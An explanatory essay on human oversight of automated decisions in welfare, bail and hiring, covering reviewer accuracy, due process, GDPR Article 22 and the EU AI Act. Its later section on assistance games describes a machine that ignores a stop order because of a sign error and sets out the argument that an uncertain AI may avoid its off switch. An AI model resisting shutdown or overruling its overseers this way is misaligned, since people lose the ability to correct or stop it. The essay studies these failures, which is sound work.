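Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues, in their paper on humanwashing, report that pairs lost accuracy when making decisions but did better at creating things. Pairs also tended to do worse than the better partner when the AI was more accurate than the person, and better when it was not.

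A person working with a program can do better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, a program 90 per cent and the two together 86 per cent, the program has helped the doctor. But a hospital that adds the doctor as a safeguard for the program has reduced accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent.

Suppose a program decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she overrides more wrong decisions than right ones, because each right decision she overrides becomes a new error.

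| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides 30% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Overrides 60% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones | 60 | 18 | 58 |

The program makes nine right decisions for every wrong one, so the reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. If the program were right 99 per cent of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely. If it were wrong half the time, any ability to tell right from wrong would help. Michigan's software was wrong so often when it worked alone that even a clerk who overturned its fraud findings at random would have corrected far more errors than she introduced. A reviewer is therefore most useful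 when the program is often wrong, which is also when the agency has the strongest reason to withdraw the program.

The table counts all errors equally, but a family may lose far more from a wrong refusal than the state loses from a wrong payment. If all 1,000 decisions were refusals, the reviewer in the third row would restore payments to 30 families who qualify and start payments to 45 who don't. She would make the office less accurate, but many people would still want her to review the decisions.

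### Reviewers who improved on the tool

Allegheny County's claim about its staff was partly right. The screeners studied by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reduced the neglect tool's racial bias. According to Lee and colleagues, following the tool alone would have left a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children entered investigations, and the screeners' decisions narrowed it to 9 per cent. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners chose the right families, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

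Bail judges vary much more. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than random overrides would have. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

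A judge's override can also bring in the bias it should remove. Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on a risk score, and Albright found that judges imposed harsher terms than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient with young offenders despite their high risk scores. If the scores predicted reoffending well, this leniency made sentences match the risk of reoffending less closely. Many people would still call it right because they think youth is a reason for mercy. Someone has to decide what a sentence is for before anyone can count such overrides as mistakes.

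Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, treated women and men more equally with a recommendation tool than without one. Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works there, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, the tool suggested 100 candidates, and recruiters could look at them or skip straight to their own search. The researchers divided the share of available women that recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so a result of 1 means equal treatment.

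| Who chose the candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The tool alone, if recruiters had contacted its top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched | 0.854 |

The benefit came from the searches recruiters made after seeing the tool's suggestions, where the figure was 0.876, rather than from the suggestions they accepted, where it was 0.791. Looking at a list with few women on it may have prompted recruiters to search for more women. However, recruiters chose when to use the tool, partly according to how hard a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the last two rows may have differed to begin with. The figures also don't show who was suitable for the jobs or who got them.

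### What a useful review requires

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt Sterz and colleagues' idea that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over her own actions and the intention to do the job properly. The studies above suggest what these requirements mean in an office.

A reviewer needs time to check a system's work. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. At Jobindex, recruiters treated men and women more equally the more closely they looked. Among recruiters who skipped the suggestions, the figure for equal treatment was 0.687 for candidates they only saw in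 a list and 0.813 for those they chose to contact.

A human reviewer also needs information that the tool did not use. Michigan's staff had only the software's mismatches to go on, and they still got many fraud findings wrong. The successful bail judges knew things that were not in the algorithm's data. Someone who reads only a score and the data behind it can catch an arithmetic mistake but can't find out that a deposit was used to pay for a funeral.

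The order in which a reviewer gets the information matters too. Prison staff in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi, which predicts whether an inmate will reoffend, and can confirm or change its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it marks as likely to reoffend do so. High agreement alone is weak evidence that staff defer too much, since they may rightly agree about many low-risk inmates. But in simulated criminal cases, the paper's participants became less accurate when they received wrong advice, especially if they saw it before making their own judgement. An agency could therefore ask staff to record an opinion before it shows them the score, although this takes longer and loses much of the saving the software was supposed to bring.

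Reviewers need the authority to do more than reject a system's output. A caseworker with no discretion can reject a calculation but not the deposit rule. The Jobindex recruiters could search for people the tool had left out, whereas a reviewer who sees only the tool's shortlist can't help anyone missing from it. Managers can also take away authority that reviewers formally have, as naviHealth reportedly did with its targets for nursing-home stays.

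Finally, the reviewer needs a reason to disagree. If an override requires a written explanation and an approval doesn't, a busy official will approve. If nobody tells her how cases turned out, she can't learn when the tool is unreliable. The professionals in the European experiment complained about this lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

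Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good result. Kentucky's judges had information, authority and strong opinions. An agency that lets staff override a tool therefore has to compare the overrides across groups, as it would the tool's own decisions.

### Sending reviewers the likeliest errors

No agency can give a reviewer an hour for each of a million decisions, but it can use software to select the ones most likely to be wrong. The larger the share of her cases that are wrong, the less accurate the reviewer has to be to correct more errors than she introduces.

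In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes a way to choose which cases a person reviews. An auditing program scores each applicant twice, once with their real details and once as if they belonged to the favoured sex, race and age group. If the second score is much higher, the case goes to the top of the reviewer's pile. In a test on 14,653 people, reviewing the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of those whom the system had rejected because of these characteristics. Reviewing people at random, or because they belonged to a disadvantaged group, found 6 per cent.

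About 130 of the 14,653 people, or roughly one in 110, were victims in this sense. The top 5 per cent included about 70 victims among about 730 people, or one in ten. The reviewer would still miss the other 60 or so victims.

The test used real American census records, but the rest of it was artificial. The "hiring system" was a simple model that Barach trained to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, and no human reviewers took part. The paper also defines victims as people whom the system would accept after the second scoring, and it uses the same scoring to rank the cases. A program that can run the second scoring on everyone could list all 130 victims. The 55 per cent therefore shows that the ranking agrees fairly well with the paper's own definition of harm, but not how well the method would find harm that someone else had identified.

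The method also left much of the inequality in place. Women's acceptance rate was 8 per cent of men's at first, and changing every decision the audit flagged raised it only to 45 per cent. Education and working hours, which the audit treated as merit, differed between men and women.

A program can flag only the kinds of error that its designers know how to look for, so it would never flag the case of the girl on the canal boat for review. A blind check of a random sample, like the one that could test Medicare's refusals, would mostly find nothing wrong, but it could reveal a kind of mistake nobody had thought of.

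### Meaningful human control

People have long debated what counts as real control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further instructions. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats took it up at United Nations talks in Geneva. Suppose a soldier must press a button before each strike, but she has ten seconds and sees only a dot that the computer has labelled hostile. She is in the loop, but she lacks meaningful control because she can't tell whether the dot is a tank or a tractor.

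In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. *Tracking* requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

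This standard is stricter than requiring a person's approval. If a caseworker has no discretion and must approve the refusal of the woman who collected money for a funeral, the arrangement fails tracking, because the purpose of the money can't change the outcome. It may also fail tracing if the caseworker doesn't know how the check works and the people who wrote it never considered whom it would harm. But the standard doesn't always require someone to review each case. When Kela's computer stops a dead recipient's payment, the system responds to the right fact, and officials who understand the rule can answer for it.

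Human control does not prevent every harm. According to Wilson and colleagues' paper on humanwashing, the philosopher Linda Eggert raises three difficulties for meaningful human control, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility. A soldier in full control can still attack civilians, treat the people she targets as objects, or be blamed for a commander's choice. Wilson and colleagues see the same difficulties in health care and finance.

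Green would move the main check from the person who handles the case to the institution that buys the tool. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process. Under this rule, Michigan would have had to show in 2013 that an unanswered questionnaire was evidence of fraud. If it had promised that staff would check each finding, it would also have had to show that they could tell a mistake from a lie with the information on their screens.

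## When does the law give a person the right to a human decision?

Green's rule would apply before an agency starts using a tool. Someone who has already been refused has to rely on whatever rights the law gives her. The rights that require the most from agencies come from an American ruling that is older than all the software described so far.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In the late 1960s, several officials had to agree before New York City could stop a person's welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first had to discuss it with him. If she still thought he was ineligible, she recommended ending the payments, and if her supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons. He had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and he could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at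 once, and the recipient could put his case in person only afterwards.

Twenty recipients sued. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantee of due process entitles a recipient to a hearing before the payments stop. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and must be able to present evidence in person and question opposing witnesses. The person who decides must be impartial and must not have taken part in the original decision. The Court reasoned that stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

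The ruling gives the recipient the right to answer the case against him before he loses the money, in front of someone who can still change the result. A human decision alone is not enough, since New York lost even though it had three officials in the loop.

An automated refusal can keep part of this, because a program can send a timely letter that gives a reason. But if the program applies a rule its designers fixed a year earlier, DeJesus has nobody to tell that he doesn't use drugs.

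The guarantee has limits even in America. The recipients in *Goldberg* were already getting aid, and people applying for the first time have a weaker claim. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the same court let the government stop disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on being poor. Since then judges have weighed what the person could lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. An agency that has never measured how often its software is wrong will struggle to argue that the risk is small. In 2016 a federal judge found Idaho's formula for disabled people's care budgets so unreliable that it violated due process.

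### What "solely automated" leaves out

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Welfare decisions usually rest on a law of this kind, so a claimant's right to reach an official can differ between countries.

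Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a gap. Suppose a bank's software proposes refusals and a clerk approves every one without reading it. If the clerk's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the customer has fewer rights than if the bank had employed no clerk. European data protection authorities have issued guidance against this, requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and that the review be more than a token gesture.

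It can be hard to tell a human decision from an automated one. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to rate a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating, according to the EDPS. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on such advice treat the system as if it were operating by itself. This recommendation is advice about good practice, not an interpretation of the law.

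In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice addressed the gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA withheld the details as trade secrets and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender couldn't explain the score either, so SCHUFA's argument would have left her with no explanation from either company.

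The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. It also treated Article 22 as a general ban that applies even if the person affected never objects.

The judgment narrows the gap but does not set a threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Reliance could be measured by showing a lender's staff different scores for similar applicants, as Lee and colleagues did with admissions officers. Those officers' decisions hardly changed, so their university's score would probably fall outside the ruling. Few customers could arrange such a test, so it would help them only if a regulator or court ordered one.

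In February 2025 the court decided what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how a change in her data would have altered the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

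In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A person could make almost any loan decision, so a strict reading of "necessary" leaves companies little room to automate. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The law firm Steptoe expected the package to significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions.

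National governments seem to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped them. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the GDPR amendments listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* do not include any on automated decisions. Talks on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which is expected in February according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

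### A duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes systems used to decide on benefits, loans and jobs. Under Article 14(4)(b), the supplier must enable the overseers to "remain aware" of their possible automation bias.

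In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, although algorithm aversion can also distort an overseer's decisions. The legislative history doesn't explain this choice.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act makes the supplier responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, when the duty should fall on the agency using the system, or at least on both. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions. The agency must choose competent overseers under Article 26, and it controls how many files each official gets, how tired she is and whether she has to answer for mistakes, all of which research links to automation bias. A supplier could try to comply by printing a warning, which would do little for an official with 15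 seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act should require measures that actually reduce the bias.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A single approval can't show that an official was biased, since she may have agreed with the system for good reasons. An inspector would need many decisions and some way of knowing the right answers.

The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 won't give a claimant a right to a human decision, but another article will let her ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision about her.

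The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so South Africa's deposit check and Kela's automated decisions would probably fall outside it, however many people they affected. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Britain, Australia and California

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make solely automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest them, and provide human intervention if asked. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. British law now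 protects people mostly after a decision rather than before it. This is reasonable for people who know their rights and have time to use them, but it does little for people who ignore the notice.

In Australia, the Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The government promised one and consulted the public on it from late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule will require organisations covered by federal privacy law to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software. This includes decisions that a person makes but to which software contributes substantially. The rule only requires disclosure, so it doesn't give people a right to a human decision.

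The government has defended plans to automate more of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which supports more than 760,000 people. Zoe O'Neill, who runs a community legal centre and represented people with Robodebt debts, argues in The New Daily's *We've seen this before* that a human signature at the end of an automated process isn't meaningful oversight. Some of her clients are afraid to ask for a review in case they lose the support they still have.

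In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people on the decision of AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar ban in October 2025. The ban faces the same difficulty as the word "solely" in European law, since a manager might approve a list of 40 people to fire in a minute. A fired worker will benefit only if courts ask what the manager knew about her and whether he could have kept her.

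### Is a person owed a human answer?

Legislators who write such rules assume that a human decision is worth guaranteeing. When the European Commission proposed an early form of Article 22 in 1990, it argued that people lose influence over powerful institutions that judge them by their "data shadow". The argument is that, as a matter of dignity, a person who has to live with a refusal should be able to reason with somebody about it and not be judged by a file alone.

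*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) collects three arguments for human oversight. The weakest is that people catch the machine's errors, since reviewers do poorly at this in experiments. The other two don't require people to be more accurate than the machine. One is that someone has to be answerable for a decision, and software has no legal personality, so it can't compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty. The other is that a person can respond to circumstances with empathy. The paper describes a teacher who asks a failing student what is wrong, learns that he looks after his siblings and gives him more time.

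The American legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible justifications and finds none of them sufficient. Machine decisions can be more accurate than human ones across a population. Many human decisions give the person affected no chance to take part, and the reasons an official gives may not be the real ones. Officials, like machines, judge people by type. He finds that wider harms to society do not justify a general right either. Huq would limit the use of machines where prediction fails for technical reasons. Elsewhere, he would let people enforce in court a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision by a system designed with accuracy, due process, privacy and equal treatment in mind.

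His reply is persuasive about who should decide first. If software wrongly refused 400 of 10,000 eligible claimants and officials would wrongly refuse 800, a right to an official at the first stage would double the wrongful refusals if everyone used it. Some claimants would also rather have a program decide than an official who dislikes them.

His reply is weaker after a refusal, because accuracy across 10,000 claims doesn't help the 400 people wrongly refused. A refused claimant often has a fact that the software lacks, while the reviewers in most experiments had no such information. If half of the 400 appeal and officials correct 80 per cent of those cases, 240 wrong refusals remain, fewer than either method would leave without appeals. Officials would also wrongly accept some appeals, and the state would have to pay those claims.

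The accountability argument doesn't strictly require a person in every case either, since one official who can change a deposit rule can answer for thousands of refusals. The dignity argument is harder to satisfy, because it concerns how an institution treats each person. An AI agent that listened and could change the result would partly satisfy it. Accuracy figures can't settle whether people would accept that, because it is a question of values.

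### Contesting the refusal after the funeral

O'Neill gives five tests for whether people can contest a decision. They should be able to understand how the agency reached it, see the information it used, challenge its assumptions, use their right to a review, and do all of this without a specialist lawyer. The program's decision to refuse the South African woman because relatives had sent her money for a funeral would have failed nearly all of these tests under the rules that the High Court struck down.

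She first needs a reason she can use. "Income above the limit" is true by the agency's definition but doesn't help her. Researchers who study *recourse*, the ability of affected people to reverse a decision, recommend telling them what would have to change for a different result. In her case that would be "you would have qualified if your deposits had been below 624 rand", from which she might learn to keep the next collection out of her bank account. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the target. In this case the target itself is wrong. In a better letter, the agency would list the six deposits with their dates, state that it treated them as income, and explain that a funeral notice or a relative's statement could show otherwise.

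She also needs enough time to reply, and the agency needs a deadline too. When *Goldberg* reached the Supreme Court, New York's rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more. The state's lawyers conceded that officials didn't keep to these limits. A deadline protects her only if missing it has consequences for the agency, for example if the claim then succeeds automatically.

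If she had been receiving the grant and lost it in the month of the funeral, the principle in *Goldberg* would require the agency to keep paying her until someone had heard her case. As a new applicant she has no payments to continue, so the agency would have to pay her provisionally to give her the same protection. The grant is 370 rand a month. If 1,000 people appeal, each appeal takes three months and 400 succeed, provisional payments cost 1.11 million rand. The state would owe 444,000 rand of that anyway, so the extra cost is the 666,000 rand paid to people who lose, most of whom couldn't repay it. Without provisional payments, 400 families who qualify would receive nothing from the state for three months. The American judges accepted a cost of this kind because the recipients were destitute.

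Whoever hears the appeal must be able to accept the funeral notice and disregard the deposits. Under Judge Twala's definition of income, they could do so without making an exception.

A successful appeal should also help people in similar cases who didn't appeal, which didn't happen after Australia's tribunal rulings on Robodebt. The agency can easily use software to search its records for everyone it refused after a similar burst of deposits. It can't tell from bank data which of them had buried a relative, so it would have to write to them all and ask.

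## Can a machine be built to find out what people need?

An agency that wrote to everyone it had refused after a burst of deposits would learn from their replies what its rule had missed, but it would already have refused them. Some AI researchers want to build machines that treat their objective as uncertain from the start and use people's reactions to learn what they want.

The usual model for such a machine is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff. The payoff depends on what the person wants, which only she knows at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what she says and does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits two research groups with introducing such games independently. An incomplete objective does the most damage when software treats it as complete, but in an assistance game the machine treats it only as a first guess.

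### Why an uncertain machine would wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision of this kind. A machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose a benefits office has a program that can move a claimant to a new benefit, which pays more but ends help with rent. The office's records don't show who relies on that help. The move is worth +10 for 80 per cent of claimants like her and −20 for the other 20 per cent, while staying on the old benefit is worth 0. The numbers are invented.

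| What happens | Calculation | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| The program moves her without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| The program does nothing | | 0 |
| It asks, and she judges correctly | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| It asks, and she approves everything | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| It asks, and she answers at random | 0.5 × 4 | 2 |

Asking a claimant who judges correctly adds 4, the harm it prevents (0.2 × 20). Asking a claimant who signs whatever the office sends adds nothing, and people often approve too readily. Getting random answers is worse than not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random answer to lightning striking the switch, because neither gives any information about what the person wants.

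A proof shows that a machine never loses by waiting for a person's decision if the person judges correctly. It gains by waiting whenever it thinks its action could turn out good or bad. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the person to make mistakes, it scores better by acting without her.

Designers can't make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it also has to choose which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

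For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. Minecraft is very different from a benefits office, because the player is present throughout and what she builds doesn't affect whether she can pay her rent.

### When waiting stops paying

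If the claimant gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the move is good or bad for her, asking is worth 8 − 12e on average. This is better than acting alone only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. The more confident the program is that a move is good, the more accurate she must be for asking to be better. If it estimated that 99 per cent of such moves were good, she would have to be wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time.

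It is sometimes right for a machine to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But a benefits program would have to estimate how often claimants make mistakes. If its designers set that estimate too high for people who struggle with official letters, the program would overrule the people who most need a say.

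Asking also takes time and effort, which the off-switch game leaves out. Suppose a harmful move would do the claimant 20 units of harm, and answering a question that prevents it would do 1 unit. The program should then ask only when the chance of a harmful move exceeds 5 per cent.

Sometimes the machine knows something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024), which Stuart Russell co-wrote, as he did the original, gives an example about deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 merely fails on 2.0, at −1, but code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0, at −5.

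If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore bypasses her half the time, even though her reasoning is sound.

If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, she could make every decision with no loss. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling her only a little more makes the best plan defer to her less. A claimant who gets a letter asking "Do you agree to this change?" is in the same position as the user. She can judge the change only if the letter says that her rent support will end.

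The machine may also become certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate +54 instead of −50. The machine then takes the risky action whatever the person says, and the more clearly she shows that she belongs to the second half, the higher its estimate of the action's value. The error affects someone in the second half in 5 per cent of all cases, which lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative even with a stop button that the machine may ignore.

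The machine was uncertain about her but not about its own formula. Carey shows that the average becomes positive again, at 0.9, if the designers make the machine obey a stop order whatever it calculates. The person asks for the safe action and stops the machine if it does anything else. This fails if the faulty machine can find a way to act that gives nobody a chance to stop it.

The years-long dispute over a machine's incentive to defer divides Russell's group at Berkeley from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the institute's objection. When people reach for the off switch, an uncertain machine learns that it has probably misjudged what they want, and letting them stop it may look like the best option.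 But it might do better by avoiding the switch, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then acting on the result. After that, its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, and a machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist the switch now.

A machine that learns what people need stops deferring to them when it runs out of useful evidence, whether or not it is right. If it has learned correctly, this does no harm, and Arbital accepts that such a machine would need no off switch. The worry is a machine whose starting assumptions lead it to a wrong answer however much it observes, like Carey's machine with the wrong sign.

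In a benefits office, the objection applies more to general values than to personal facts. A program can't finish learning about a claimant's circumstances, because they can change: somebody in her family may die next month. But the program might learn of the death from her bank records and messages without ever asking her. A legal right to respond before the office refuses her claim protects her better than the program's uncertainty does, because she keeps that right even when the program becomes confident.

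### Passing hard cases to a person

A simpler way to use uncertainty is to let a program decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to an official. The obvious rule is to hand over any case in which the program's confidence is low. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed an improvement, *learning to defer*, in which training also accounts for how well the official handles each kind of case.

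The difference shows up when the official finds the same cases hard. Suppose an office has 1,000 claims, with these invented error rates:

| Type of claim | Number | Program wrong | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wage | 800 | 2% | 5% |
| Irregular deposits | 100 | 40% | 15% |
| Papers in a language the official can't read | 100 | 30% | 40% |

The program alone makes 86 errors. If it passes both types of claim that it finds hard to the official, the office makes 71 errors. If it passes only the irregular deposits, where the official does better than the program, the office makes 61 errors and the official reads half as many files.

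In tests with simulated decision-makers, Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer improved accuracy or fairness even when the decision-maker was biased. But an agency can train such a system only if it has past cases with both the official's decision and the right answer. It seldom has the right answer for people it refused who never contacted it again.

### Agents that ask

An AI agent built on a language model can ask a person questions directly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC measured how often agents do so. They removed a necessary detail from office tasks and let the agents question a simulated user who knew it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through the work,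 and Claude asked its first 50 per cent of the way through.

That is late if the missing detail is the goal itself. An agent might spend 30 steps building a report before it finds out that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar ones. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues turned off the agents' questions and supplied the missing detail themselves at fixed points. On a set of short tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78 per cent of the time, nearly as often as agents with full instructions (80 per cent). The success rate fell to 50 per cent when they learned it 30 per cent of the way through, and to 39 per cent at 70 per cent, about the same as if they had never learned it. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

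These results come mostly from the short tasks. On the office tasks, where the researchers counted the questions, early information about the goal made no reliable difference, because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. On the software repair tasks, agents that got the detail near the end still did better than agents that never got it, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

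More questions don't guarantee better work. GPT-5.2 completed 3 per cent of its sessions and Claude 11 per cent, although the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to their questions. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for this study, used a language model to grade the questions that agents asked. In trials where agents asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked too many in 38 per cent, and Gemini models asked too few in 31 per cent. Across all models, the share of trials with too few questions rose from 26 to 48 per cent among tasks that failed.

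Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only told to ask when unsure either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. The other is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

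Other training methods have helped. *SpeakRL* (2025) raised a model's success rate from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent on a standard set of customer-service conversations. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, and it matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8 per cent with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. These methods need tasks with a known right answer, such as a program that passes its tests, and nobody has a comparable answer for how many hours of care a person needs.

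*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three responses an agent can have to a vague request: asking about it, stating an assumption and carrying on, or not noticing the problem. A benefits office could use stated assumptions to pay claimants while it waits for their replies. Its program could write, "We have treated your six deposits as gifts and paid your grant. Tell us if any were wages."

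### People who do not answer

The simulated user in Gulati and colleagues' study answered every question, but many real claimants would not, and those in greatest need are often the least able to reply.

Suppose an office asks 100 claimants whether they can afford food. Eighty reply, and 8 of them say no. Of the 20 who don't reply, 12 can't afford food either. A program that learns only from the replies will estimate that 10 per cent can't afford food, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Asking more people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 10 per cent.

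The office must also decide how the program should handle claimants who don't reply. Suppose that 60 per cent of the silent claimants in the earlier example rely on help with rent. If the program treats silence as consent and moves them, the average result is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. If it leaves them where they are, the result is 0. Michigan's software treated silence as proof of fraud, which is worse than either. The program can't learn the 60 per cent figure from replies, so the office would have to send someone to visit a random sample of the people who didn't answer. This is expensive, but a small sample would show whether they differ from those who did.

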